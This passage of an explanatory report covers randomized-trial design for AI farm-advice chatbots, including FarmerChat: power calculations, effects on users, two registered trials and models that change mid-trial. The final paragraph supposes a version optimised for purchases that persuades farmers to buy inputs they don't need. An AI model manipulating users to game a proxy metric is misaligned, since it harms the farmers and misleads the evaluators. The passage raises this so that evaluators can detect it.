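A team can measure harm by comparing how often bad outcomes occur among people offered the service and in the control group, since it can't identify each person it harmed. If 12% of households offered the service sold an animal to raise cash and 8% of the control group did, the offer caused about 4 more households in 100 to sell. The survey should ask everyone the same questions about debts, distress sales and skipped meals, because the control group can't answer questions about harm from advice it wasn't offered.

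The team should also choose in advance which groups to examine separately, such as the poorest half. An effect confined to that half is harder to detect because only half of the sample provides evidence of it. To detect harm to non-users, for example through lower crop prices, the trial needs a control group far enough from the users to sell in different markets.

### The effect on users

Suppose a quarter of the farmers who are offered a chatbot use it, and nobody in the control villages does. If the offer raises adoption by 2 points, the effect on users is four times as large:

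2 / 0.25 = 8 points.

The range of uncertainty grows by the same factor. If the 95% range for the effect of the offer is 0.2 to 3.8 points, the range for the effect on users is 0.8 to 15.2 points.

The assumption that the offer has no effect on non-users often fails for farm advice, because farmers share it. In the 60 Decibels survey, 79% of FarmerChat users had passed on its advice in the past month, and about a third of those had told more than ten people. Suppose the three-quarters of farmers who never open the chatbot gain half a point from hearing its advice secondhand. Their gains account for 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 of the 2 points, so the effect on users is (2 − 0.375) / 0.25 = 6.5 points instead of 8.

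Some farmers in the control villages may also find the chatbot on their own. If 5% do, the difference in use is 20 points and the effect on users is 2 / 0.2 = 10 points. This figure describes only people who used the chatbot because of the offer. People who would have found it anyway may benefit more or less.

Counting only heavy users, as teams are often tempted to do, gives the correct effect only if people who asked fewer questions gained nothing. For example, if 5% of the farmers asked at least ten questions, dividing the 2-point effect by 0.05 gives an effect of 40 points for those farmers.

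Comparing heavy users with the control group is no better. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week test of an AI science tutor in English secondary schools. Pupils randomly offered the tutor scored about 2.6 marks out of 35 more than pupils who revised as usual. An earlier analysis that kept only pupils who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions found larger apparent gains. Harrison and colleagues decline to call these larger figures effects, because pupils who answer more questions may be keener or more able.

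### How many people a trial needs

A trial has 80% power if it would find a statistically significant effect four times in five when the effect is real. For a comparison of two shares, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the share of the control group that adopts, p₂ is the share expected with the advisor, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 10% to 12%, the trial needs

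7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800 people per group.

That number applies if the team assigns people individually. If it assigns whole villages, it has to multiply the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per village in the study and ρ, the intra-village correlation, is the share of the variation in adoption that lies between villages. With ten people per village and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, so each group needs about 5,600 people in 560 villages. With five people per village, each group needs fewer people, about 4,600, but more villages, 920. The better choice depends on how much interviews cost relative to travel.

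Low take-up makes a trial more expensive because it requires a larger sample. If the chatbot raises adoption by 8 percentage points among users but only one farmer in eight uses it, offering it raises adoption by 1 point on average, and the trial needs about 14,700 people per group before adjusting for clustering by village. Spending money to get people to try the service can therefore save more than it costs, as long as the team would offer the same help at scale.

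*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, which would raise the required sample from 3,800 to about 6,500, or to 9,400 in villages of ten. A ministry choosing between cheap services could reasonably accept weaker evidence, but it should set its threshold before seeing the results.

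### Two trials of FarmerChat

Few trials of AI services like these have been completed, as J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* notes. Two trials of FarmerChat are under way, with no published results yet.

*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is a registered trial with 3,000 farmers in 600 villages of Nakuru County, Kenya. In 150 villages, field staff help farmers install the app and advise them on how to ask questions. In another 150, farmers watch a short video about a local farmer, meant to raise their ambitions. A third 150 get both, and the rest get neither. The researchers will measure farmers' knowledge, use of advice, adoption and sense of control over decisions, and then their harvests and income. The trial covers two seasons and ends in March 2027.

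The registry entry gives no minimum detectable effect. With five farmers per village and a correlation of 0.05 within villages, comparing the 300 app villages with the other 300 could reliably detect a rise in adoption from 10% to about 13.6%. If the app raised adoption by only 2 points, as text messages did, the trial would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting a significant effect. Data collected before the app arrived may improve these odds. A null result for adoption would rule out large effects, but not an effect as small as that of the text messages.

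An April 2026 amendment in the AEA RCT Registry also changed the trial while it was running. Of the 300 app villages, 100 will get extra sign-up sessions for other farmers, 100 will get meetings where users share experiences and give feedback to Digital Green, and 100 will get nothing more. Once these additions start, months after the first farmers got the app, comparing all 300 app villages with the others no longer measures the effect of the app alone. The researchers can use only the 100 villages with no additions, but from a base of 10%, that smaller comparison could reliably detect only gains of about 5.5 percentage points or more.

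The second trial tests a different route to farmers, through government extension agents. AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) describes 2,600 farmers across 317 villages in the Oromia region, with one agent per village. In 106 villages, the agents learn to use FarmerChat. In another 106, they also encourage farmers with phones to use it. The remaining 105 villages are the control group. The trial runs until January 2028.

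Comparing the first two groups of villages will show whether giving farmers the app is worthwhile when their agent already has it. That matters for people without smartphones, who can benefit only through an agent. But the researchers can't estimate the app's effect on farmers who use it by dividing the difference from the control group by farmers' use of it, because an agent with better information may also help farmers who never open the app.

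The entry gives the smallest detectable effect on fertilizer use as both 0.17 standard deviations and 3.5 points from a base of 45%. These figures conflict if fertilizer use is a yes-or-no question, because 0.17 standard deviations is then about 8.5 points. In that case, the trial would probably miss a gain of 5 points, which the text-message results would imply from that base. The 3.5-point figure could be right if the researchers use a measure that varies less between farmers, such as the share of land fertilized. For farm revenue, the smallest detectable gain is about 21%, more than three times the 6% average income gain that the 2025 meta-analysis found for digital information.

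Neither trial gives farmers credit, inputs or a buyer. If farmers' knowledge rises but adoption doesn't, the possible reasons will include lack of means, distrust of the advice, unprofitable advice and a sample too small to detect a change in adoption.

### Separating information from means

The Kenyan trial tests the app and a video in every combination. Replacing the video with a voucher would have tested both information and the means to act on it in the same 600 villages, with every village counting towards both comparisons. The estimate of how far their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects would have twice the margin of error of either comparison. If about 20% of farmers adopted on average, 600 villages would be enough to reliably detect an extra gain of about 9 percentage points. In the Tanzanian soil-test trial, the extra gain was 37 percentage points.

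A team can also separate the choice of recommendation from the means to follow it. It would randomly assign villages to a control group or one of three services:

- the standard recommendation
- the best recommendation within the user's budget and labour
- the same budget-based recommendation, plus an offer of credit or delivery

The difference in results between the first two services is the value of fitting the advice to the user's constraints, which no trial of farm advice has yet measured on its own. The difference between the last two is the value of the added means. The first two services differ only in software, so they cost nearly the same to run. The difference in their results may be small, though, so that comparison needs the most villages.

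When a team can't refuse the service to anyone, the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests randomizing when people get access, or randomly encouraging some people to use a service that is open to everyone. Staggered access can't measure long-term effects, because no control group remains once everyone has the service. Encouragement creates a smaller difference in use between the groups than if one group had no access. If it raises use from 20% to 30%, an 8-point effect on users becomes a 0.8-point difference between the groups, which takes more than 20,000 people per group to detect.

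### When the model changes during the trial

A trial of farm advice takes at least a season, and the developer may replace the model several times in that period, which Harrison and colleagues call a moving intervention. The results may therefore apply to a product that no longer exists.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the whole system, not just the language model. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) describes a system that matches patients with medical studies. Before most of its tests, the team fixed the code, prompts, model, settings and search method. In a test with live cases, the team let the list of available studies update weekly and used the current list at each review. The paper recommends treating any substantial change as a new system that needs fresh checks. Developers of an AI farm advisor could similarly fix the software, let weather and price data update,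 and store the data behind each answer.

Freezing the model may keep farmers in the trial on a worse version than the one available to everyone else, and the company that hosts the model may withdraw it. The team should still fix any dangerous error it knows about, so the trial plan should allow safety fixes and require a record of each. The public entries for the two FarmerChat trials don't mention a fixed version, while Digital Green continues to retrain and redesign the app.

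The alternative is to evaluate the service as its developer maintains and updates it, which is often what a ministry is buying. Suppose adoption rises by 2 points in the first season and 4 in the second, after an update. The improvement could come from the new model, from farmers' experience with the app, or from better rains that made the advice more profitable. If the team keeps a random half of the app villages on the old version for the second season, it can separate the effect of the update from the effects of experience and rain.

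The control group's options change too. If more farmers start asking a general chatbot on their own phones, a specialised advisor will add less even if its answers stay just as good. In each survey, evaluators should ask everyone, including the control group, which AI tools they used for farm decisions. In the English schools, some pupils in the control group were already revising with other digital platforms, so the trial measured what the tutor added to those.

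Harrison and colleagues propose running a series of short randomized trials, each testing the current version, and pooling the results. This suits outcomes that appear within weeks, such as understanding, purchases or the feasible share, but it can't replace a trial that lasts until harvest. Their own four-week trial lost 31% of its pupils before the final test, and more from the control group than from the group with the tutor, so short trials can also be biased by dropout.

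IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* combines a full trial with comparisons between versions. Once the product is stable, a team runs a full trial against a control group. It then compares each new version with the previous one among existing users, if necessary using early signs that predicted the final outcome in the full trial. If the trial found a gain of 2 points and a later version does 1 point better than the original, the estimated gain becomes 3 points. This estimate holds only if the users, the product's purpose and the alternatives have stayed much the same, and IDinsight recommends a new trial when they haven't.

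The early signs need checking as well. Suppose purchases predicted harvests in the first trial, and the developer then selects versions that increase purchases. A later version could do this by persuading farmers to buy inputs they don't need, and purchases would stop predicting harvests. The team can guard against this by weighing the harvests of a small random sample of users and control farmers each season, even when it isn't running a full trial.
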